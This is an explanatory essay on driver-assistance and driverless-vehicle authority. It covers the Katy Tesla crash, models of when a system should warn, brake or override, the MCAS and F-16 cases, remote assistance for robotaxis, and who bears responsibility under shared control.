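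On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on at a junction in Katy, Texas, where a residential street ends and drivers have to turn. It crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside, and the driver had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's partial automation. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed, and the speed limit was 30 mph.

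The NTSB is still investigating all aspects of the crash and has not determined its probable cause. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), the pedal data suggest that the software was not to blame. In its own account, the NTSB does not draw that conclusion or explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July. Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* reports the criminal complaint's allegations, including that he fully pressed the accelerator for about six seconds and did not brake in the last minute. Avila's family has sued Tesla and the driver, alleging that the car had defects and accelerated unintentionally, according to *Tesla Lawsuit Filed Over Death of Martha Avila*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a statement by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, that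 the accelerator was still pressed after the crash.

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver wanted to go faster | His phone held recent searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid" | He did not brake, even with a house straight ahead |
| He lost consciousness | He told medical staff that he had "passed out" | Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack |
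| He mistook the accelerator for the brake | He never touched the brake, and the accelerator was reportedly still down after impact | He had allegedly used the accelerator to go through a stop sign moments earlier |
| The car accelerated by itself | The family alleges it | Investigators found no mechanical failure or stuck pedal |

It is also unclear who was steering. An investigator wrote in the complaint that pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed while the system keeps steering. But the complaint also alleges that the system began a left turn towards the next delivery, and that the wheel straightened as the driver pressed the accelerator harder. The driver may have held the wheel straight, or the software may have abandoned the turn because the car was now going too fast to make it. If it was the software, the driver's override of the speed also changed how the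 system steered.

If the pedal data are right, the car followed the last-word rule. No public evidence suggests that the driver knew of a reason to accelerate or was correcting a system error. He may well turn out to be responsible, but his responsibility did not protect Avila.

If the car had been limited to 40 mph on that street, it would have had about 30% of the kinetic energy it had at 73 mph, the speed in the complaint. Such a limit would have helped whether the driver was impatient, confused or unconscious, but might not have helped if a fault in the car caused the acceleration, because the same fault could have disabled the limit. If the pedal had only pushed back against the driver's foot, the driver could have overridden it by pressing it to the floor.

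One crash cannot show how often machines should overrule people. Drivers who accelerate out of danger seldom attract an investigation.

### When the computer may act first

Inagaki argued in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011) that whether an assistance system can help a driver who has misread the road depends on how much authority the system has. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) compare what a computer can achieve by warning the driver with what it can achieve by acting.

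They start with a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. The computer's checks on the traffic and on the driver must both be right, and a warning also requires the driver to act on it:

- chance that a warning prevents the accident = *P*(recognises danger) × *P*(recognises inaction) × *P*(driver acts on warning)
- chance that automatic braking prevents it = *P*(recognises danger) × *P*(recognises inaction)

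With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, a warning prevents 75% of accidents and automatic braking 94%. The extra factor for warnings, 0.8 here, cannot exceed 1, so braking never does worse than warning. This result assumes that automatic braking always works once the computer applies it. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently, which is plausible because a fault in the camera is unlikely to affect the brake pedal's sensor.

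A computer that brakes for the driver will mistake a safe situation for an unsafe one as often as a computer that only warns, but needless braking is worse than a needless warning because the car behind may hit the braking car. Either system could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information. Waiting does more harm to a system that warns than to one that brakes, however, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

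In another case, a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer has to infer what the driver intends, perhaps from repeated glances at the mirror, and then check whether the lane is clear. It could warn the driver, or it could use hard protection, which ignores the driver's steering for a while, or soft protection, which makes the wheel stiffer but still lets the driver turn it.

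Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it works even if the driver doesn't give up the lane change. It also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because it stops the driver from making a safe lane change. With soft protection, the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder.

If the computer wrongly infers that a driver wants to change lanes, the driver may not notice either kind of protection, because they feel the resistance only when they turn the wheel. A needless warning, by contrast, would annoy them.

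Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machines sometimes need to take authority without waiting for the human to give it. Their equations show how often each design would prevent an accident or interfere needlessly. But the equations don't account for how much each outcome matters, so they cannot show how confident a computer should be before it acts.

### How sure the system should be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unhandled hazard costs 100 and a needless intervention costs 5. The human fails to deal with 20% of real hazards, and the system fails to deal with 5%. Let *q* be the probability that a hazard is real. The expected costs are:

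- waiting for the human: 100 × 0.20 × *q* = 20*q*
- intervening: 5(1 − *q*) + 100 × 0.05 × *q* = 5

The system should therefore intervene when *q* exceeds 0.25. It doesn't need to be sure, or even to think the hazard more likely than not, because a missed hazard is so much worse than a needless intervention. The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Intervene when *q* exceeds |
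|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| A distracted human misses 60% of hazards | 0.08 |
| An attentive human misses 6% | 0.83 |
| A needless intervention costs 50 | 0.77 |

A car that monitors its driver well could therefore act early for a distracted driver and leave an attentive one alone.

Being able to warn the driver can raise the threshold for intervening. Suppose a warning reduces the human's failures from 20% to 8%, and a needless warning carries a loss of only 0.5. The expected loss from warning is then 0.5 + 7.5*q*, so the system should warn when *q* is between 0.04 and 0.6 and intervene above 0.6. Once the driver has no time left to respond, a warning is useless and the threshold for intervening returns to 0.25.

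Reaching even 25% can be difficult when hazards are rare. Suppose a system checks 100,000 situations, of which 100 are dangerous, and its sensor flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. It flags 95 real hazards and 999 false ones, so *q* is only 8.7% after a flag. If the system requires two independent sensors to agree, it flags about 90 real hazards and 10 false ones. This raises *q* to 90%, but the system misses about ten real hazards instead of five.

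Automated systems in real cars have braked when there was nothing to avoid. According to Notebookcheck, hundreds of Tesla drivers complained to NHTSA about this, and the agency closed its investigation in July 2026 after new reports had fallen to a handful.

The harm from a needless stop may also be far greater than 5. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases from October 2025 in which Teslas with driver assistance active stopped on American motorways. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Nobody has publicly established why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep.

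### Warnings, brakes and limits

Designers can choose among several kinds of intervention, which differ in how much they leave to the driver:

| Design | What the system does | What the driver can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Alerts the driver | Ignore it |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes when a collision is imminent | Steer and, in many cars, cancel the braking |
| Minimal correction | Changes the driver's input just enough to keep the car safe | Anything within the safe limits |
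| Soft limit | Resists the driver's input | Push through the resistance |
| Hard limit | Ignores the driver's input for a time | Nothing until it ends |

Many cars combine warning and braking. A Tesla first warns the driver of a collision and may brake if the driver does not act, according to *Collision Avoidance Assist* in the Model Y manual. Drivers can set the warnings to come earlier or later, or turn them off, but the warnings come back on at the start of the next drive.

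Minimal correction leaves the driver in charge until the car approaches the edge of a safe range, or envelope. The software predicts which inputs would keep the car inside the envelope and picks the one closest to the driver's own. Suppose the system steps in when the car must brake at 5 metres per second squared to stop before an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) reaches that point 40 metres from the obstacle, because 20² ÷ (2 × 40) = 5. The system then adds 2 if the driver is already braking at 3, and nothing if the driver is braking at 6.

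Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Toyota's research institute developed this idea and called it parallel autonomy because the software plans in parallel with the driver. Toyota's Guardian concept is similar. In 2019 Gill Pratt, then the head of Toyota's institute, compared it to a modern fighter jet, in which a computer translates the pilot's commands into movements that keep the aircraft within safe limits.

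An envelope avoids the worst problem with blending two steering commands. If a driver steers 10 degrees left around a box in the road, and the path is clear, the software leaves that angle unchanged, even if it had planned to go right. But the envelope depends on the sensors, and if they register a barrier that does not exist, the software may steer the car away from a safe gap.

In September 2026, Tesla announced Automatic Collision Evasion, which can take over a car that a human is driving. According to release notes quoted by Gear Live (2026), the system can switch on Full Self-Driving if a collision is imminent and emergency braking may not be enough, if the driver is heavily distracted, or if the driver has turned the automation off by accident.

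The driver's authority over the feature depends on the control used. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla artık kazadan kaçmak için kontrolü devralabilecek*, the accelerator temporarily stops working, while light braking slows the car without ending the manoeuvre. The driver must turn the steering wheel firmly to cancel the manoeuvre, DonanımHaber reports in *Sürücüye güven kalmadı*. This arrangement is nearly the reverse of the one in Katy, where the accelerator overrode the system. Electrek notes that Tesla has not said whether drivers can turn the feature off or how the software determines that steering is safer than braking.

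The collision part of the feature would not have applied in Katy because it works only on motorways. The part for inattentive drivers works on other roads at speeds between about 36 and 137 km/h, according to Türkiye Gazetesi. Whether it would have detected the problem in Katy depends on what the driver was doing, which nobody has established.

Whether a limit should be soft or hard depends partly on which interventions drivers would cancel. In the example with a threshold of 0.25, suppose that drivers cancel 80% of needless interventions, which cuts their average cost from 5 to 1. They also cancel 10% of the interventions that would have worked, and then fail to avoid the hazard. The expected cost of a soft limit is:

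1(1 − *q*) + 100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) × *q* = 1 + 13.5*q*

A hard limit still carries a loss of 5, so it is better than a soft limit only when *q* is above about 0.3. Between 0.15 and 0.3, the soft limit is best, and below 0.15 the system should wait. The more often drivers cancel good interventions in a panic, the stronger the case for a hard limit.

Drivers may resist hard limits even when these would make them safer. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested the braking and lane-change cases in a driving simulator in 2007 and 2008, with a computer that never made errors. Participants readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a system that blocked their lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may be reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they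 want. To reduce this resistance, they recommend soft protection, which lets the driver take authority back.

### Two aircraft that overruled their pilots

The US Air Force has fitted an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to F-16 fighters since 2014. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to pull up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to lose the room it needs to clear the ground, the software rolls it upright, pulls it up and gives control back to the pilot. In 2016, the system rescued a student pilot who had blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

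The software waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so already, so *q* is very high by then. The designers also ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and they gave the pilot a way to cancel the manoeuvre. A needless pull-up usually does little harm because the sky above is empty. Cars have no equally safe manoeuvre, because braking or swerving can put them in the path of other traffic.

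Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes that followed killed 346 people.

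The pilots could override MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, the captain overrode it more than 20 times. Two other switches would have stopped it permanently, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. A different crew had used those two switches on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely.

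By the time of the second crash, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, pilots had instructions to use the switches, and the crew did. But the switches also cut the electric power for adjusting the tail, and the crew could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air at high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it now compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the nose is too high, and never so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it by pulling on the column.

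The pilots in the MCAS crashes formally had final authority, but they had no method of cancelling the system's commands that they knew about and could carry out in time. The crashes therefore don't prove, as is often claimed, that humans need final authority. The F-16 system also overrides its pilots, but it acts on better evidence than MCAS did and only for a few seconds.

### Drivers who expect a rescue

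Drivers may behave differently once they know the car will intervene. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested this with 300 people in 150 pairs. Each person controlled a small robotic car over the internet and drove it toward their partner's car on a single-lane track. Players earned more money the sooner they reached the far end, but leaving the track cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so partners could take turns giving way.

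Some cars automatically stopped once when they came close to an obstacle. Others swerved at the last moment if the driver had not. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds in which only one car gave way, without messages | Rounds that were part of turn-taking, without messages | The same, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
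| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave players time to work out who should yield, but it did not clearly reduce crashes. With automatic steering, crashes became rarer, but players almost stopped giving way. They drove faster and sent fewer messages, and without messaging they let the automatic steering swerve for them 88% of the time.

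The incentives explain much of this. Suppose an unobstructed run is worth 10, swerving by hand subtracts 3, and a crash is worth 0. Without assistance, a player who expects the other to go straight should swerve, because 7 is better than 0. If automatic swerving subtracts only 2, going straight yields 8 when the other player also goes straight and 10 when the other swerves. Swerving by hand yields 7 either way, so going straight is always better.

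Taking turns would still earn an average of 8.5 per round, slightly more than the 8 from letting both cars swerve automatically. In the experiment, however, players with automatic steering earned more than those in any other condition, including the pairs who took turns, even though they had lost the habit of giving way. Players were more satisfied with partners who had yielded to them, so losing that habit may still have mattered to them.

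Shirado and colleagues also switched automatic steering off halfway through the game for some pairs. Those pairs did not give way significantly more often afterwards. This suggests that the effect can outlast the system, but there were only 15 such pairs and they had just five more rounds to adapt.

The experiment used toy cars that could not hurt anyone, and both players knew that the other had the same assistance. Real drivers would probably take fewer chances, but the result still undermines the cost example's assumption that the human's failure rate stays the same once the system can intervene. If the human misses 20% of hazards and the system independently fails on 5%, 1% go unhandled. If drivers left 88% of hazards to the system, as the players did with their swerves, at least 4.4% would go unhandled. That is still much lower than the 20% for a human driving alone, but more than four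 times the rate the designers would have expected.

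## Automated vehicles that ask a remote human

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to take over. When its software cannot determine what to do, it can defer to a person in an office, perhaps on another continent, by sending them a question.

### Advising and driving from a distance

In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path while the car's software keeps control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. In remote driving, the person steers. A slow connection harms remote driving more, because someone who sees the road late also steers late. With remote assistance, the car can keep avoiding obstacles while it waits for a reply.

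In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, replied that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks remotely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Only Tesla said its staff may drive a car remotely.

| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
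| Motional | Approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another path |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's usual limits |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest lanes or paths; prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h), with a tool that staff have only ever used in training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |

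The line between advising and driving is open to dispute. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that a single input can make someone a driver, and suggests that a Waymo car may in effect drop to Level 2 for tens of seconds while it asks for help. That seems to overstate the remote worker's role, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout and Waymo's staff do not. But Koopman is right that advice can determine what a car does. If a stationary car moves off because someone answered "no", that person made the decision, even though the software carried it out.

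### One request from start to finish

Waymo runs about 3,000 driverless taxis in American cities. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks where an unusual arrangement of cones makes it hard to tell which lane is closed. Together with the company's letter to Markey, it describes these steps:

1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It may do this even when it could proceed confidently.
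2. Software passes the question to a free worker, or agent, who has the right certification for it.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and at a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
5. The car compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
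6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a question from any car in the fleet.

According to Waymo's letter, the car gets an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and most of the time it resolves the question by itself before the answer arrives. If the car still cannot move, a roadside crew may have to collect it. A police officer at the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas, got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

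### What the car can reject

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. In Waymo's example, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route.

This check works well for obstacles, since the car doesn't need the agent's help to detect a cyclist. It is weaker when the question is about what something means. A car asks whether a vehicle is a school bus because it has little evidence of its own, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The road past a stopped school bus can also be clear, in which case a check for collisions wouldn't stop the car from driving on.

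### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

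The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

A remote worker's wrong answer therefore played a part, since the car stopped correctly before receiving it and passed illegally afterwards. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". It also has not said that remote staff were involved in the other Austin cases under investigation, such as one on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on 25 March. One wrong answer cannot explain all these cases, and Waymo had already announced a recall in December to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

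*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. A delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely cause, because both the bus and the car were stationary. Since the agent was in Michigan, the case is poor evidence against Waymo's use of staff abroad.

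### How the question can mislead the human

The agent in Austin had to say in a single answer whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "no" could mean that either was false. Asking whether the car should wait would have been closer to the actual decision. Nobody has shown that the wording caused the error, but any question affects what a person pays attention to.

Suppose a car stops behind a van and asks a remote agent, "Can I pass this parked vehicle?" The agent sees that the van is empty and answers "yes". Beyond the van, a road worker is holding up a stop sign. If the software has classified the worker as an ordinary pedestrian, the 3D picture will show one, and the agent will notice the sign only by examining the video. The agent's answer about the van is correct, but the car should have asked about the road worker.

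Agents who approve a car's own plan can easily miss a bad one if nearly every plan is sound, just as people can easily miss rare hazards on the road. Waymo's agents also have a reason to hurry, because the company measures their handling time as well as their accuracy.

The two kinds of misplaced trust can combine. An agent may approve a doubtful plan because they believe the car will reject anything unsafe, while the car goes ahead because the agent approved. The plan is then carried out without a safety check by either one.

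Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. This would catch some mistakes but double the agents' work on those questions.

### Too many questions at once

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The average number of workers busy at any moment is:

1,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 8.3

If each car sends 12 requests an hour, the same calculation gives 100 workers.

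A company with 20 workers on duty would have more than it needs on a normal day. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. Suppose that something makes every car stop after each five minutes of driving, ask for help and wait for the answer. Only 40 cars a minute can set off again, and each drives for five minutes, so on average 40 × 5 = 200 cars are moving. The other 800 each wait about 800 ÷ 40 = 20 minutes.

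A small team can serve a large fleet only because the cars usually need help at different times. An event that leads one car to request help may lead all of them to request it at once. Better calibrated software would send fewer needless requests, but a policy of requesting help that is sensibly cautious for one car can still stop a whole fleet.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution dating from the company's early operations, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

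In a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights failed, and the cars had no notable trouble with them |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at junctions |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot |

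Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

In Waymo's account, as in the invented example, more requests led to slower answers and stationary cars. The company did not give the number of requests or the length of the waits, so outsiders cannot calculate how understaffed it was. If each car made 12 requests an hour, 829 cars would keep 83 workers busy, but the cars were not all in the area at the same time.

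Two weeks after the filing, Waymo told Markey that a car usually resolves its own question before an agent replies. According to the filing, however, the cars were designed to wait for an answer at these junctions.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to move Waymo cars in person at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, since many cars stopped more than once.

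Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Answering requests one by one may not clear a jam, even when there are enough agents. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. An agent helping a car at the back of the queue can't get it moving until the car at the front has gone.

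Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. These measures should help in another power cut, but might do little if the next surge in requests has a different cause, such as flooding.

### Staffing and delays

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars in the fleet. About half are in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A US team handles crashes and other complex events.

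Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

Markey's office compared the time a signal takes to travel one way between a vehicle and a remote worker:

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres; 250 from abroad |
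| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from the car; 80 to the car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it identifies no such limit for remote assistance. Transmission delay hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for a remote human's answer. The shortest stops Waymo counted in San Francisco lasted 480 times as long as its signal delay from abroad. Tesla's signal delay would be more useful to know, because its staff can drive the cars remotely. A car at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, before the remote driver has begun to react.

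### Few rules and missing figures

No federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States, according to Markey's office. The industry has written its own guidance, and in 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo followed it. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the San Francisco outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

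California has gone further. It already regulates the training of remote staff, and since 1 July 2026 it has required operators of driverless cars to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Each car must also let nearby emergency workers speak to a remote human. A state bill described by the California Senate Committee on Transportation (2026) proposed further requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers.

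All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo calls this a trade secret. It said the same about its figures for stops during the outage, which it later published. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Without the total number of interactions, this does not show that its cars need less help overall.

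How often cars ask for help matters because even rare mistakes add up. Suppose agents answer one question in 1,000 wrongly. If 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour for ten hours a day, agents will give 30 wrong answers a day. At 12 questions an hour, they will give 360. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it should be able to calculate how often its cars ask for help and estimate from its audits how often the answers are wrong.

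## Who answers for a vehicle that two parties control

Unlike the remote agent in Austin, who had live video and a question to answer, a driver who supervises partial automation has a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road. When such a car crashes, the driver is the obvious person to hold responsible.

### The case against the supervising driver

The argument that a supervising driver is always responsible has four premises:

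1. The driver agreed to supervise the system.
2. The driver had the authority to intervene.
3. The driver was able to intervene.
4. Anyone who agrees to prevent a harm, and has the authority and ability to prevent it, is responsible if they fail to.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her friend Dillon Angulo. Tesla (2025) stated in a court filing that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

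The first premise depends on what the driver thought they were agreeing to. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, and this road had both. But in a 2016 commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and the footage turned out to be staged. A driver who believed the commercial might agree to supervise without realising how much supervision the system needed.

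McGee also had more direct warnings. In the three months he owned the car, it disabled Autopilot 23 times because he had ignored alerts about his inattention, including once on the day of the crash. He almost certainly knew he was supposed to pay attention. But he could switch Autopilot back on by putting the car in park and then back into drive, and drivers may not see a penalty they can undo in seconds as a sign of serious danger.

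The second premise is usually true under partial automation, because the driver can brake or steer at any time. It would be false in a car with a hard limit that the driver could not override.

The third premise causes the most trouble because "able" has two meanings. A licensed, sober driver with working pedals is able to brake in general, but being able to prevent a particular crash also takes enough attention and time. If a system steers well for an hour, then swerves towards a cyclist one second before impact, a driver who needs 1.6 seconds to respond cannot prevent the collision. That response time is about average for an urgent takeover under partial automation.

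A defender of the argument can reply that drivers often make themselves unable to respond. A drunk driver may be incapable of braking in time, but chose to drink and then drive. McGee likewise chose to reach for his phone. According to Tesla, he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

The reply does not work for every driver. In the test-track experiment described earlier, 21 people crashed while looking straight at an obstacle. They had made no reckless choice beforehand, unless using the system counts as one. If watching passively for long periods makes most people less ready to act, a manufacturer with data from thousands of drivers can predict this better than any one driver can.

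So a supervising driver is often, but not always, responsible. Even when all four premises are true, they do not show that only the driver is responsible. McGee could have watched the road, but Tesla could also have prevented Autopilot from working there.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that a human operator can play a similar role for an automated system. When something goes wrong, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

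The 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, has some of these features. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of a lorry trailer against a bright sky. But Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) point out in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* that the press focused on the driver. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though later inquiries found no evidence for it.

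After the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the employee in the driver's seat eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone. However, Uber's engineers had chosen to delay hard braking and rely on her instead.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" does not fit every driver who gets blamed. McGee controlled the car's speed and chose to take his eyes off the road, and it is fair to blame him for those choices. He would be a moral crumple zone only if he also took the blame for Tesla's decisions, such as where Autopilot could operate.

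### Meaningful human control

Elish describes how blame can go to the wrong person. The idea of meaningful human control is an attempt to specify how designers could prevent this. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and understands their own responsibility for it.

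Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) explain in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* that the reasons can range from moral ones, such as obeying the rules of the road, to wanting to get home, overtake a lorry or steer slightly left. Tracking does not require anyone to touch the controls. For example, a car that stops by itself at a stop sign is responding to the reasons of the lawmakers who require it to stop and the people who cross there.

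The condition is harder to apply when reasons conflict. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which was a reason for the car to go faster, but the stop sign was a reason for it to stop. The car followed the pedal. Whether that counts as tracking depends on whose reasons are relevant. This is a moral question, and engineers cannot answer it by measuring how closely a car follows its driver's input.

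Tracing also gives a mixed result in Key Largo, because the understanding of the system and the opportunity to act belonged to different people. McGee was in the car, but he may not have understood Autopilot's limits. Tesla's instructions show that the company knew the system was unsuited to such roads, but nobody from Tesla was there to intervene.

Later researchers turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can check. George and colleagues list them:

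1. The designers define the situations in which the system may morally operate, and something keeps it within them.
2. The human and the system have compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. The human has enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
4. Each action of the system is linked to a human who is aware of being responsible.

The Model S lacked a mechanism for the first property, because nothing restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The third property includes the ability to intervene, so a driver who has the right to intervene but not enough time does not satisfy it.

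Drivers' feelings are a poor guide to whether a system has these properties. Suryana and colleagues analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In 26 remarks, a driver felt safe about how the car braked, but in seven of these the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to take over quickly, not because the system tracked their reasons. One nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. The study does not show how common this attitude is, because the participants were volunteers recruited through social media and the counts are of remarks rather than drivers.

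### Feeling responsible

The overtaking experiment by George and colleagues, which compared shared with traded steering, also tested whether drivers' sense of control and responsibility matched what they did. The 24 participants, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Wearing a virtual reality headset, each drove once manually and then four times with each kind of automation, in random order. After every drive, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about, for example, having sufficient control or feeling responsible for the driving.

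The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measured behaviour. Only one held: drivers felt that the car understood them better when they and the system pulled against each other less. The predictions about control and responsibility all failed.

| Rating | Behaviour expected to go with a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | Faster reaction to the system's failure | The reverse: slower reactions went with higher ratings |
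| Sufficient control | Gentler, steadier steering; a smoother path; more time before a collision | No clear link |
| Responsible | More frequent interventions | No clear link |
| Responsible | Greater departure from the system's planned path | No clear link |

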